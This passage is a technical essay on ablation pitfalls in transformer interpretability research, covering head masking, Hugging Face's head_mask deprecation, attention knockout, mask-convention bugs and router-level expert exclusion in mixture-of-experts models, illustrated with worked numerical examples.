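Masking every head in a sequential block also changes what the feed-forward layer adds, because that layer reads the attention output. This doesn't happen in a parallel block. For example, ignoring normalisation, suppose a single-channel stream has x = 2, attention adds 1, and the feed-forward layer returns the part of its input that exceeds 2.

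In the sequential block, the feed-forward layer receives 3 and returns 1, so the block outputs 4. With attention masked, it receives 2 and returns 0, so the block outputs 2. In the parallel block, the feed-forward layer receives 2 and returns 0 in both cases, so the output falls from 3 to 2. Attention added 1 in both designs, but masking it lowers the output by 2 in the sequential block and by 1 in the parallel block. If masking every head does less damage in a parallel model than in a sequential one, this difference in wiring may be why, and the heads may matter just as much in both.

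OLMo-2 normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. If every head is zeroed and there is no bias, the normalised output is zero too. If a model combined this design with an output bias, the normalisation would enlarge the bias left over after masking. In the two-head example, the full output (2, 6, 4, 4) has a root mean square of 4.24, while the bias (0, 1, 0, 1) alone has one of 0.71. Normalisation divides by the root mean square, so with every head off, the bias would enter the stream six times as large as in the unaltered run.

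Uniform hook names can hide these differences. In compatibility mode, TransformerLens gives the inputs to the attention and feed-forward layers the same names across architectures. In most models these names refer to the stream before normalisation. TransformerLens lists OLMo 2 and BERT-style models as exceptions, where the hooks read the stream after attention, so the same ablation script would edit a different vector in those models.

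### Hybrid models

In an ordinary transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so masking every head in every layer makes each prediction depend only on a single token and its position. This isn't true of hybrid models, because many of their layers move information between positions by other means.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, is a recent example. Hugging Face's *Architectural Comparison*, a discussion thread about the model, quotes its layout:

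10 × (3 × (Gated DeltaNet → MoE) → 1 × (Gated Attention → MoE))

This makes 40 layers, of which ten use softmax attention and 30 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. A mask over the heads of the ten softmax layers does not cover the other 30, in which tokens also exchange information. The thread gives the same layout for the preceding model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

The Qwen3.5 code in MaxText, Google's library for training language models, builds an attention layer whenever the layer's index plus one is divisible by a fixed interval. With an interval of four and counting from zero, these are layers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 39. Three DeltaNet layers run before the first of them, so the vectors that reach the model's first softmax head already contain information from earlier tokens.

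Linear attention has no table of weights over earlier tokens. Each head keeps a matrix of fixed size as a memory, which it updates at every token. In simplified form, with keys, values and queries as row vectors,

S_t = g_t S_{t−1} + k_tᵀ v_t

output at t = q_t S_t

The number g_t lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly old content fades. (Gated DeltaNet also corrects what the memory already holds for a key before it writes the new value.) Suppose every key and query is 1, g is always 0.5, and three tokens have the values 4, 0 and 2. The memory goes from 4 to 2 to 3. The layer therefore outputs 3 at the third token, and 1 of that 3 comes from the first token. This calculation doesn't use a softmax, so a hook on attention scores would have nothing to edit.

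Other hybrids have similar proportions. Raschka's *hybrid attention* describes Kimi Linear as having 20 layers of a related linear attention and 7 softmax layers, so a mask over its softmax heads would miss 20 of its 27 layers. Some models use state-space modules instead of linear attention. These also carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next, and a mask over attention heads misses them too.

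The word "head" is also ambiguous. Raschka notes that the linear-attention layers of Qwen3-Next, an earlier hybrid with the same three-to-one pattern, have one fading factor per head, so they have heads too. Whether "all heads" includes them depends on the code. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_next module* treats attention as an optional part of each layer, because most layers lack the standard kind. A script that collects every standard attention hook would presumably find hooks in only a quarter of the layers and skip the rest without warning.

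Suppose a researcher masks the ten attention layers of Qwen3.6 and the model still answers questions about the start of a long prompt. The researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model answers without moving information between tokens, because the other 30 layers could still have moved it. A simple test is to change one early token while the mask is active. If every source of token mixing is off, the logits at the last position stay the same.

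Masking only the ten softmax layers can still help show what softmax attention contributes. Softmax attention can look up a specific earlier token, whereas linear attention has to compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. If the masked model could still identify the topic but could no longer copy a long number, this would suggest that exact lookup depends on softmax attention. To remove all token mixing, the researcher would also have to zero the outputs of the 30 DeltaNet layers before the blocks add them to the residual stream.

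Before applying W_O, the softmax layers in these models multiply each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current input. Zeroing the input to W_O still removes the heads completely. But any value bias would also pass through the gate, so its contribution would vary with the text and could not be folded into a constant output bias.

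## The head mask argument in Hugging Face Transformers

For several years, many models in the Transformers library accepted a `head_mask` argument, which let researchers switch off attention heads without writing a hook. The mask was a table of ones and zeros with one entry per head. When a model applied it, the result matched that of a correct pre-hook on the output projection. But in some later versions, several models accepted the argument and ignored it under default settings. In an experiment run that way, every head would appear unimportant, whatever the task.

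### What the argument computed

Hugging Face's version 4 documentation for BioGPT, a biomedical language model, defines head_mask as a "mask to nullify selected heads of the self-attention modules". A 1 keeps a head and a 0 switches it off. In GPT-2 and many other models, a mask with a single row applied to every layer, so a researcher who passed twelve values with a 0 for head 3 switched off head 3 in all twelve layers.

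The masking happened after the softmax and before the weighted sum of the values. In simplified form, the code in the attention layer was

```
weights = softmax(scores)
weights = weights * head_mask[layer]   # one number per head
z = weights @ values
```

The number m_h for head h is the same for every pair of tokens, so it factors out of the sum:

Σ_j (m_h A_ij) v_j = m_h Σ_j A_ij v_j = m_h z_h

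When m_h = 0, z_h is zero and the head adds nothing to the residual stream. The code doesn't renormalise the attention weights after multiplying them by the mask, so this is subtraction, not blocking.

The value bias disappears too, because the masked weights sum to zero instead of one. Huang's pre-hook on c_proj produces the same result.

Hugging Face's *Add head_mask/decoder_head_mask for BART* later extended the argument to BART and five related model families. These models have separate encoder and decoder stacks, each with its own mask, so passing only head_mask leaves the decoder's heads unmasked. The tests add up the attention weights that the model returns for a head and compare the total with zero. This check is sensible, but it requires a model that can return its attention weights.

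### Early results from head masks

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) used masks of this kind in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* to study how many heads a trained model needs. They gave each head a 0-or-1 switch, ξ_h, which has the same effect as `head_mask`.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" tests two models, one of which translates English into French and has 96 encoder heads. With every head active, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, is 36.05. Switching off the encoder heads one at a time changes the score significantly for only 8 of the 96, and 4 of those 8 changes are improvements. The significance threshold is p < 0.01, so about one head in 96 would pass it by chance.

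Most layers also keep working with a single head. The clearest exception is the last encoder-decoder attention layer, where keeping only the best of 16 heads lowers the translation model's score by 13.56 BLEU points. When heads are removed from the whole model together, the translation model can lose about 20% of them and BERT about 40% before performance drops sharply.

Michel and colleagues conclude that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because removing several heads together can have a large effect, as the earlier example of four heads showed. The results hold up reasonably well across datasets. The effects of removing each head, measured on one test set, correlate at more than 0.5 with those measured on a test set from a different domain.

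To choose which heads to remove together, the paper uses gradients. It scores each head by

I_h = average over examples of |∂L / ∂ξ_h|

where L is the model's loss. This measures how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in the head's switch, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass per example. The paper finds that removing heads in this order is faster and works better than ordering them by their single-head ablation scores.

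### Why fused attention could not apply the mask

Transformers can compute attention in several ways. The plain one is called "eager", and Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes it as "a simple matrix multiplication without any optimization on top". Eager attention builds the full table of attention weights in memory, which for a text of 4,096 tokens has about 16.8 million entries per head in every layer. The code can therefore multiply the table by a head mask before using it.

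Faster implementations avoid writing out this table by using fused kernels, which are programs that do several steps of a calculation on the graphics processor in one go. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that FlashAttention-2 splits the computation into small blocks that fit in fast on-chip memory.

A small example shows how a kernel can get the right answer without the table. Suppose three tokens have exponentiated scores of 1, 3 and 4 and values of 2, 4 and 1.5. The kernel reads the first two tokens and keeps only two running totals:

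sum of exponentiated scores = 1 + 3 = 4

weighted sum of values = 1 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 14

The third token brings these totals to 8 and 20, so the output is 20 / 8 = 2.5. Real kernels also rescale the totals as they go, to avoid overflow. The kernel never has to compute the attention weights, which are 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8, so outside code can't insert a head mask between the softmax and the weighted sum.

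The usual fast choice is SDPA (scaled dot-product attention), a PyTorch function that selects one of several implementations depending on the hardware and inputs. All of them return the heads' outputs but not their attention weights.

This limitation came from where the library applied the mask. Because m_h factors out of the sum, multiplying z_h by m_h after the kernel has finished gives the same result as multiplying the attention weights by m_h beforehand. A pre-hook on W_O does this, so it works with eager, SDPA and FlashAttention.

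### When the default changed

Hugging Face began making SDPA the default around December 2023, but each model switched only when it gained SDPA code. A request on Hugging Face's issue tracker, with comments from that month, lists the steps for converting more models, and BERT was added later.

The default also depended on the user's machine. According to the BioGPT page, models with SDPA code used it by default with PyTorch 2.1.1 or later. If SDPA was unavailable and the user hadn't asked for a particular implementation, the loading code fell back to eager. The same script could therefore use different implementations on a laptop and a cluster.

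At first this did not harm ablation experiments that used the default. When BERT gained SDPA support, Hugging Face documented that passing head_mask would trigger a warning and switch the model to the slower eager code, which applied the mask.

FlashAttention-2 was less safe than SDPA. In the version of BART's code before the next change, the FlashAttention-2 class accepted a head mask as an argument. It raised an error if the user asked for attention weights, but had no similar check for the mask. Head masks may therefore have had no effect for users who chose FlashAttention-2, while SDPA users still got the fallback.

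Hugging Face then removed the fallback too. *Remove head mask in generative models*, which was in the code by July 2025, deletes the condition that sent masked calls to eager in the SDPA classes of ALBERT, BART, BioGPT and GPTBigCode, among others. It also adds a note to the documentation of 17 models, including OPT and Whisper, that all implementations other than eager ignore `head_mask`. The solution given in the note is to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`.

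For the four models named above, the effect of passing a head mask changed as follows:

| Stage | Model loaded with eager | Model loaded with SDPA |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fallback was deleted | The model applies the mask | The model prints a warning, switches to eager and applies the mask |
| Afterwards, in version 4 | The model applies the mask | The model ignores the mask |

SDPA can't return attention weights, so after the change these classes still switched to eager when the user requested the weights. But the rewritten fallback no longer passed the head mask along, so the eager calculation ran without masking. The user could at least detect the problem in this case, because the supposedly masked head had non-zero weights.

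GPT-2, which many head-ablation studies use, isn't among the 17 models whose documentation received the note, but this doesn't show that its head mask worked with SDPA in every release. Anyone rechecking an old GPT-2 result needs to know the exact versions of Transformers and PyTorch it used, and has to read the attention code in that Transformers release.

### A null result that looks plausible

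If a researcher loads BART with default settings after the fallback's deletion and masks each head in turn, accuracy does not change. It also stays the same when the researcher masks ten heads together or all of them.

The last result should raise suspicion, but the single-head results might not. Michel and colleagues had already found no significant change for 88 of 96 encoder heads, so a researcher who knows this literature half expects most heads to look redundant and could mistake the results of an inactive mask for confirmation of that finding.

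Masking a redundant head still changes the results a little, whereas a mask that never runs changes nothing. In Michel and colleagues' table of the 96 encoder heads, only three changes round to 0.00 BLEU, and the rest range from a loss of 0.53 to a gain of 0.24. Comparing logits is better than comparing accuracy, which can hide this difference because a small effect may not change any answers.

Even with logits, an inactive mask might not give differences of exactly zero, because changing the batch size between the baseline and the masked run can alter rounding, especially in half precision. In older versions with the fallback, the baseline can use SDPA while the masked run uses eager, so part of the measured difference comes from changing implementations. Loading the model with eager for both runs avoids this.

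Comparisons between models are where I'd expect the most misleading conclusions — a risk that is easy to overlook.

If one model runs on eager attention and the other on SDPA, the first will appear to depend on particular heads and the second to spread the same skill across all its heads. A control group of random heads doesn't help, because masking either the chosen heads or the random ones has zero measured effect in the second model.

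Gradient scores fail more visibly when the model ignores the mask. The loss then doesn't depend on the mask, so PyTorch returns no gradient for it, and code that reads the gradient gets an empty value and will usually crash. A script that only runs the model forwards won't raise this error.

### Removal in version 5

Hugging Face released version 5 of Transformers on January 26, 2026, according to the *release notes* (2026). The entry in Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* begins "No more head masking" and adds that the feature "only worked for eager". It groups head masking with other features that only a few old models supported and new models no longer included, and it recommends that anyone who needs them stay on version 4. The same release removed head pruning, the other built-in way to remove a head, which deleted the head's parameters outright.

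Removing an argument normally makes old scripts that use it fail with an error, which is better than ignoring it. But the release notes also list the change "All models now accept kwargs in their forward methods". In Python, kwargs are named arguments that a function accepts without declaring them. According to Hugging Face's page on attention backends, models built on the library's newer attention interface pass these arguments to the attention function, which has to accept names it doesn't use.

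An old script's `head_mask` could therefore be passed through the whole model and have no effect. A particular model might instead reject it, and the entry on head masking doesn't specify which happens. A quick test is to call the model with a made-up argument name. If that raises no error, the lack of an error for `head_mask` doesn't show that the model applied the mask.

Other settings have failed silently too. Hugging Face later fixed a bug in GPT-2 that made SDPA and FlashAttention ignore options for scaling the attention scores. A user also reported to Hugging Face that a model had lost its causal mask after they changed a minor detail of its attention function. The mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so without it the model had access to the words it was supposed to predict.

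The second case matters for anyone who wants to rebuild head_mask in version 5. The attention interface allows a custom function that calls SDPA and then multiplies each head's output by 0 or 1, which would work for the reason given above. But the user must also register a matching function for the ordinary attention mask. Otherwise the library skips creating that mask, and the ablated run may differ from the baseline in which tokens can attend to each other as well as in which heads are on. A pre-hook on W_O avoids this risk because it does not change the attention function.

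## Blocking attention through its scores

The `head_mask` argument zeroed a head's output after the softmax. Blocking instead acts before the softmax, preventing attention between chosen pairs of tokens while the head keeps running. Researchers use this technique, called attention knockout, to trace how information travels from one part of a text to another.

The method comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Their prompts give a subject and a relation, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and the model should continue with "Apple". It makes this prediction at the last token, so information about Beats Music has to reach that position through an attention layer. To stop position r from reading position c in a layer, the paper changes one entry of the mask that the model adds to its attention scores:

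M_rc = −∞ for every head in the layer

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the softmax gives that pair no weight.

The paper tests a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 queries that the model answers correctly. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowers the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens in earlier layers lowers the probability by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues conclude that the last position first collects the relation and then the subject.

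Each knockout covers a window of layers, 9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. Blocking only one layer would miss information that had already crossed in an earlier layer, a problem the paper calls leakage. A window reduces leakage but makes the result less precise, since 9 of 48 layers is almost a fifth of the model. The knockout also applies to every head in the window, so it can't show which heads carried the information.

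Indirect routes stay open too. The word "owned" could collect information about the subject, which the last token could then read. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) tests for such routes in language models that take audio input. It separately blocks the prompt text from reading the audio, the answer from reading the audio, and the answer from reading the prompt. *Deneb-Vritra* studies prompts with several options and distinguishes ten kinds of path. One runs from an option's description straight to its marker. Another runs from the description to the option's name, which the marker could then read.

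### Where the blocked weight goes

Suppose a head has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Blocking the first token removes 7.39 from the sum, so its weight falls to 0 and the other two weights roughly triple, to 0.731 and 0.269.

In general, if the blocked token b had weight A_b and value v_b, the head's output changes from z to

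z' = (z − A_b v_b) / (1 − A_b)

The numerator subtracts the blocked token's contribution. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the other tokens' contributions, by a factor of 1.05 if the blocked token had a weight of 0.05 and by a factor of 20 if it had a weight of 0.95.

With values of 1, 4 and 2 for the three tokens, the head's output changes as follows:

| | Weights | Head output |
|---|---|---|
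| Unaltered | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.82 |
| First token's value set to zero | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.16 |
| First token knocked out | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | 3.46 |

In this example, zeroing the value lowers the output by about a third, while the knockout nearly doubles it. Geva and colleagues describe a method by Mohebbi and colleagues, which zeroes value vectors, as having the same blocking effect as their own. The two methods do have the same effect on what the head can read from the blocked token, but they pass different vectors on to the rest of the model.

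Blocking more tokens doesn't always do more damage. Geva and colleagues also count how often an attention layer's output at the last position, translated into vocabulary scores, ranks the model's eventual answer first. In GPT-2, this happens in at least one layer for 68.2% of queries. Blocking the whole subject lowers the figure to 30.2%, while blocking every position except the last, including the subject, lowers it only to 32.9%.

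The same happens when the paper blocks the non-subject tokens other than the last (42.1%) and then also blocks all of the subject except its final token (44.4%). These differences are small and may be noise, but redistribution could also explain them, because each additional blocked token leaves more attention weight for the remaining tokens.

### Knocking out paths in single heads

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, apply knockout to a few chosen heads. One of their questions is whether a festival should pick a Chinese presenter, a Caucasian American presenter, or either for a talk on Feng Shui. They measure how much less a model favours "either" when one of the identities is associated with the topic than in an otherwise identical prompt where neither is, and call this difference binding strength.

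For each of four model families, the paper finds two or three heads whose attention from the identities to the topic helps distinguish the two types of prompt. It then blocks the associated identity's tokens from attending to the topic in those heads. Binding strength falls by 9% to 23% across eight models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of each family.

As a control, the paper blocks the same path for the identity that has no association with the topic. In the instruction-tuned models, this raises binding strength by 5% to 6%. Because the control has the opposite effect, general disruption of attention is a poor explanation for the fall. But the control effect is between a quarter and nearly half as large as the main one, so blocking a supposedly irrelevant path still affects binding strength. Redistributed attention may be part of the reason. The blocked path may also have carried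 useful information that this identity and the topic don't match.

A second control blocks the associated identity's path in randomly chosen heads from the same layers. None of 400 random sets had as large an effect as the heads the paper selected, and the average change was close to zero. I find this less convincing than it looks, because the paper selected its heads by their attention to the topic, and random heads probably attend little to it. If a path has a weight of 0.01, blocking it moves the head's output by about 1% of the distance between that output and the blocked value. Heads with similar weights on the same path would make a stricter comparison.

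The paper also varies the strength of the intervention:

output = o_KO + α (o_normal − o_KO)

Here o_normal is the head's usual output and o_KO is its output under knockout, so α = 0 is a full knockout and α = 1 leaves the head unchanged. At α between 2 and 3, binding strength rises 5% to 11% above normal in four of the eight models. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it drops substantially at α = 3. The term in brackets equals A_b (v_b − o_KO), so raising α amplifies the topic's value and also subtracts more of what the other tokens supply.

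Floro and Benedetto treat the 9% to 23% drop as a lower bound on the heads' involvement, partly because later layers can compensate for the knockout. "Lower bound" seems too strong to me, because the extra weight on other tokens could have caused some of the drop.

### Masking every key

A researcher might try to switch off a whole head by blocking all the tokens it can attend to. Whether this works depends on what the code does to the scores.

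Adding the same moderate number to every score has no effect. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, because the common factor e^c cancels:

e^(s_j + c) / Σ_k e^(s_k + c) = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

Subtracting 10 from the scores 2, 1 and 0 gives −8, −9 and −10, and the weights are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. (The softmax in a mixture-of-experts router has the same property.)

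Whether a value is moderate depends on numerical precision. In the 16-bit format float16, numbers near 10,000 are spaced 8 apart. If the code subtracts 10,000 from the three scores in float16, all three results round to −10,000 and the attention becomes uniform. In 32-bit precision, the differences between the scores survive and the mask has no effect. The model's format alone doesn't determine which happens, because intermediate results can be kept in a different precision. According to the PyTorch documentation, the basic implementation of *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* keeps them in 32 bits even when its inputs have 16.

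Replacing every score with the same finite number gives uniform attention. PyTorch's *Add a private _safe_softmax* shows four scores of −1,000,000 turning into four weights of 0.25. The head still runs and adds the average of the value vectors. If the causal mask uses the same finite number, future tokens get an equal share, so one future token alongside three permitted tokens gets a quarter of the weight.

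Setting every score in a row to minus infinity makes an ordinary softmax divide zero by zero and return NaN ("not a number") for the whole row. Any calculation that uses a NaN normally gives another NaN, so the output projection spreads it to every channel and later attention layers carry it to other positions. The final logits are usually NaN as well, which makes the failure easy to notice.

According to PyTorch's release notes, SDPA has returned zeros instead of NaN for fully masked rows since version 2.5. The code change covers the basic implementation and two faster ones, the flash kernel for CPUs and the memory-efficient kernel for Nvidia GPUs. It doesn't mention cuDNN, another implementation, which the same release made the default on H100 and newer GPUs, so anyone using that hardware should test a fully masked row first.

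The documentation is little help here because its reference code for SDPA still calls the ordinary softmax, which would return NaN. PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.14 in September, so most current installations should be well past the change, but an older ablation study may have used a version that predates it.

| How the code masks every key | Attention weights | Effect on the head |
|---|---|---|
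| Adds the same moderate number to all scores | Unchanged | None |
| Replaces all scores with one finite number | Uniform, possibly over future tokens too | It adds an average of the values |
| Minus infinity with an ordinary softmax, or with SDPA before PyTorch 2.5 | NaN | The model's output becomes NaN |
| Minus infinity with SDPA from PyTorch 2.5, in the implementations covered | All zero | It adds nothing |

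Only the last row matches zeroing z_h with a pre-hook on the output projection. The pre-hook is simpler and gives the same result on every version.

### True, false and minus infinity

Many masking errors come from confusion over what a mask's entries mean. SDPA accepts two kinds of mask. In a true/false mask, True keeps a pair of tokens in attention. SDPA adds a numeric mask to the scores, so 0 keeps a pair and minus infinity blocks it.

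PyTorch's MultiheadAttention module uses True in the opposite way, to mark entries to mask out. Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.modules.multihead_attention* contains a function just for converting masks between the PyTorch module and xFormers, an attention library in which True means keep.

Suppose a researcher tries to block the first of the three tokens by passing SDPA a mask that marks it True and the others False. The head attends only to the first token. At positions where the researcher wanted to block nothing, every mask entry is False, so the head can't attend to anything. Before version 2.5, this produced NaNs, which would have exposed the mistake. Now the head outputs zeros and the run continues.

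Using a numeric mask of ones and zeros as if it were a true/false mask causes a subtler error. In the PyTorch forum thread *Use attn_mask to enforce causality in MultiheadAttention?*, a user passes eight identical tokens through the module with 1 for permitted pairs and 0 for future ones. The first token should attend only to itself, but its weight on itself is 0.2797 and its weight on each of the seven later tokens is 0.1029. The module adds the mask to the scores, and adding 1 to a score multiplies its exponential by only 2.72, so 72% of the first token's attention still goes to future tokens.

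In the three-token example, a mask of (0, 1, 1) meant to block the first token would only lower its weight from 0.665 to 0.422. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting small effect for evidence that the path matters little.

An implementation can also get the order of the indices wrong. Geva and colleagues put the reading token first in M_rc, while *Map the Flow* (2025), which applies knockout to video language models, puts the token being read first. If someone confuses the two conventions, the code blocks an earlier token from reading a later one. The causal mask already blocks this, so the knockout changes nothing.

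### Two errors in a widely used library

Hugging Face's Transformers library has also had mistakes of this kind, including one that affected Meta's Llama 4 models and was fixed around May 2025. Transformers' *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* explains that the code converted a numeric causal mask to true/false values. The numeric mask used 0 for permitted entries and a very large negative number for blocked ones, but the conversion turns 0 into False and any other number into True. SDPA therefore blocked every permitted token and allowed every future one. The developer who fixed the error suspected that nobody had tested the SDPA version thoroughly.

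An ablation run with this error would be useless. No tokens follow the last token of a prompt, so it would attend to nothing, and from PyTorch 2.5 every head would normally output zero there. Zeroing any head at that position would therefore change nothing, and all heads would look unimportant.

A knockout added to the numeric mask would have the opposite of its intended effect. If the researcher set the last token's entry for the subject to minus infinity, the conversion would turn that entry into True. The last token could then attend only to the subject, and the probability of the answer might well go up.

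The second error is the lost causal mask from the previous section, which affects custom attention functions registered without a matching mask function. *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*, which Transformers adopted around May 2026, explains that the library sets the mask to None in this case. It adds a warning and copyable code to the documentation but doesn't change the library's behavior.

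If an ablation written as a custom attention function lets tokens attend to later ones, the effect depends on the test. If the test scores every token of a text, the model can copy from later words, so its error could fall and the ablation would look harmless or even beneficial. If the test scores only the last token of a prompt, there are no later words to copy, but the earlier tokens' vectors still change because they now contain information from later tokens.

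Running the custom function with nothing ablated exposes the problem, since its output should match the original model's up to rounding.

TorchLean is a project that proves properties of neural-network code. According to *BugZoo*, its page on attention-mask bugs, accuracy tests alone rarely reveal these bugs. The page's example instead checks that every weight on a future token is exactly zero. But requesting the weights can itself cause problems. The page cites two bug reports in which the user requested them. In one, MultiheadAttention ignored its causal setting, and in the other, fully masked heads gave NaN.

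### What a knockout result supports

A successful knockout supports a claim about the path it blocks. Roughly, Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the answer becomes much less likely when the last position can't attend to the subject in certain layers and the freed attention weight goes to other tokens. They stress that this tests where information propagates, not where the model stores it. The result also doesn't show that the heads are dispensable for everything else, because they keep running throughout.

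Blocking a path through its attention scores shifts its weight to other tokens, so the experiment needs a control for that shift. *Deneb-Vritra* blocks other kinds of path in the same layers, on the grounds that a knockout changes the computation and not the input. The comparison is most informative if the control paths originally carried about as much attention as the path of interest, because both knockouts then shift a similar amount of weight to other tokens.

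The starting accuracy matters as well. *Direct or Mediated?* mainly uses examples that the model already solves reliably, and says the method depends on this. *Map the Flow* reports relative changes in the answer's probability, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both count as −50%, though the second might reflect little more than a slight change in a guess.

A knockout with no effect is weaker evidence than one with a large effect. The information may have crossed before the blocked window or travelled through a third token, or attention in later layers may have changed in response.

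## Excluding experts at the router

Lowering an expert's router score far enough replaces it with the next expert in the ranking and usually changes the weights of the experts that stay. How much this alters the layer's output depends on how the router turns scores into weights.

### A worked example

Take a layer with four experts whose router scores for some token are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The layer selects two experts (k = 2), applies a softmax to the scores and renormalises the two weights. The exponentials of the scores are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so expert 1 gets 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) = 0.731 and expert 2 gets 0.269. If a researcher sets expert 1's score to minus infinity, the router selects experts 2 and 3, with weights of 0.731 and 0.269:

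before: 0.731 E_1(x) + 0.269 E_2(x)

after: 0.731 E_2(x) + 0.269 E_3(x)

The same two numbers appear again only because the scores are evenly spaced. Expert 2's weight has nearly tripled and expert 3 is new, so the mask changes the layer's output by

−0.731 E_1(x) + 0.462 E_2(x) + 0.269 E_3(x)

Only the first term comes from removing expert 1's direct contribution. Suppose experts 1, 2 and 3 return 4, 2 and 5 in some channel of the residual stream. The unaltered layer outputs 3.46, of which expert 1 supplies 2.92. Subtracting that contribution would leave 0.54, whereas excluding expert 1 at the router gives 2.81. If expert 3 had returned 7.4 instead of 5, exclusion would have given 3.45, and expert 1 would have seemed to have almost no effect even though it supplied most of the original output.

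*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) argues that biasing the router's scores changes only which experts run. It reasons that each expert in the layer still receives the same input, so a researcher can attribute any change in the output to the choice of experts. The inputs do stay the same, but the weights on the experts' outputs change too, unless the code computes them from the unbiased scores. In the example, part of the effect comes from expert 2, which runs in both cases.

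A researcher could isolate the effect of the swap by keeping expert 2's weight at 0.269 and giving expert 3 the 0.731 that expert 1 had. The output would then rise from 3.46 to 4.19, whereas ordinary exclusion lowered it to 2.81. *What MoE Routing Controls* also swaps in random or matched experts as controls, which helps show whether the choice of replacement matters or any replacement would have the same effect.

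### Other ways of computing the weights

*Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) writes out two functions that routers use to turn scores into weights, softmax and sigmoid, each with or without renormalisation. With a softmax and no renormalisation, the four experts in the example have probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, and the two selected experts keep theirs as weights. The result of a mask then depends on whether it acts before or after the softmax:

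| Mask on expert 1, before top-k selection | Weights if the layer renormalises | Weights if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | Expert 1: 0.731, expert 2: 0.269 | Expert 1: 0.644, expert 2: 0.237 |
| Score set to minus infinity | Expert 2: 0.731, expert 3: 0.269 | Expert 2: 0.665, expert 3: 0.245 |
| Score set to the lowest in the layer (0) | Expert 2: 0.731, expert 3: 0.269 | Expert 2: 0.610, expert 3: 0.225 |
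| Probability set to 0 after the softmax | Expert 2: 0.731, expert 3: 0.269 | Expert 2: 0.237, expert 3: 0.087 |

The three masks give the same weights if the layer renormalises them. If it doesn't, setting the masked expert's score to minus infinity multiplies every other expert's probability by 1 / (1 − p), where p is the masked expert's original probability. Masking after the softmax doesn't change the other probabilities, so the total weight falls from 0.881 to 0.324. The layer would probably then add a much smaller vector to the residual stream, and the model could get worse for that reason alone.

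In a model without renormalisation, masking an expert that the router hadn't selected can also change the output. Setting expert 4's score to minus infinity raises the two active weights from 0.644 and 0.237 to 0.665 and 0.245. Masking a control set of experts that never run on the test prompts would therefore have a small effect in such a model and none in one that renormalises.

A sigmoid converts each score independently to a number between 0 and 1. The scores 3, 2 and 1 become 0.953, 0.881 and 0.731, so after renormalisation experts 1 and 2 have weights of 0.520 and 0.480. Excluding expert 1 gives experts 2 and 3 weights of 0.546 and 0.454. Expert 2's weight changes little, and nearly all of the effect comes from expert 3 replacing expert 1. The same mask on the same scores is therefore a different intervention in the two kinds of model.

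Some sigmoid routers have an extra step that can let a masked expert be selected. DeepSeek-V3's router adds a correction to each expert's sigmoid value to even out the load, and uses the corrected values for selection but not for the weights. Setting an expert's logit to minus infinity makes its sigmoid value zero, but a large correction could still lift the expert into the top k, where it would take up a place with a weight of zero. To prevent this, the mask needs to be applied to the corrected values.

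### Why the router can't exclude every expert

Masking every attention head in a layer is at least a possible experiment. At the router, the equivalent usually fails because top-k selection ranks the experts and returns k of them, however low their scores are. With the same four scores and a softmax, masks over all the experts have the following effects:

| Mask on all four experts | Weights if the layer renormalises | Weights if it does not |
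|---|---|---|
| Subtract 10 from every score | Experts 1 and 2, unchanged | Experts 1 and 2, unchanged |
| Set every score to −1,000 | 0.5 each for two experts | 0.25 each for two experts |
| Set every score to minus infinity | Undefined (NaN) | Undefined (NaN) |
| Set every probability to 0 after the softmax | Undefined (0 / 0) | 0 each, so the routed output is zero |

Subtracting the same number from every score preserves the ranking, and the shift cancels in the softmax, as it does in attention. A sigmoid router also keeps the same experts, but the shift changes their weights. Subtracting 10 from each score changes the weights from 0.520 and 0.480 to 0.731 and 0.269, because the sigmoid of a very negative number is almost equal to the exponential of that number.

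When the scores are equal, the choice of experts depends on how the top-k function breaks ties. If it favours low indices, the layer sends every token to experts 1 and 2, even though a researcher might think that all the experts are off.

Only the last row of the table removes all the routed experts, and only if the layer doesn't renormalise. Even then, the layer selects two experts and multiplies their outputs by zero. In other models, removing every routed expert requires a mask on the experts' outputs.

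A mask that leaves fewer than k experts causes a similar problem. Suppose a researcher masks experts 1, 2 and 3, leaving only expert 4 for two places. If the mask sets the three scores to minus infinity, the router still has to select a masked expert, but it gives that expert a weight of zero and expert 4 a weight of 1. The layer then runs with one expert instead of two, which the researcher may not have intended. If the mask instead sets the three scores to the layer's minimum, all four experts tie at 0, and two masked experts could run with a weight of 0.5 each.

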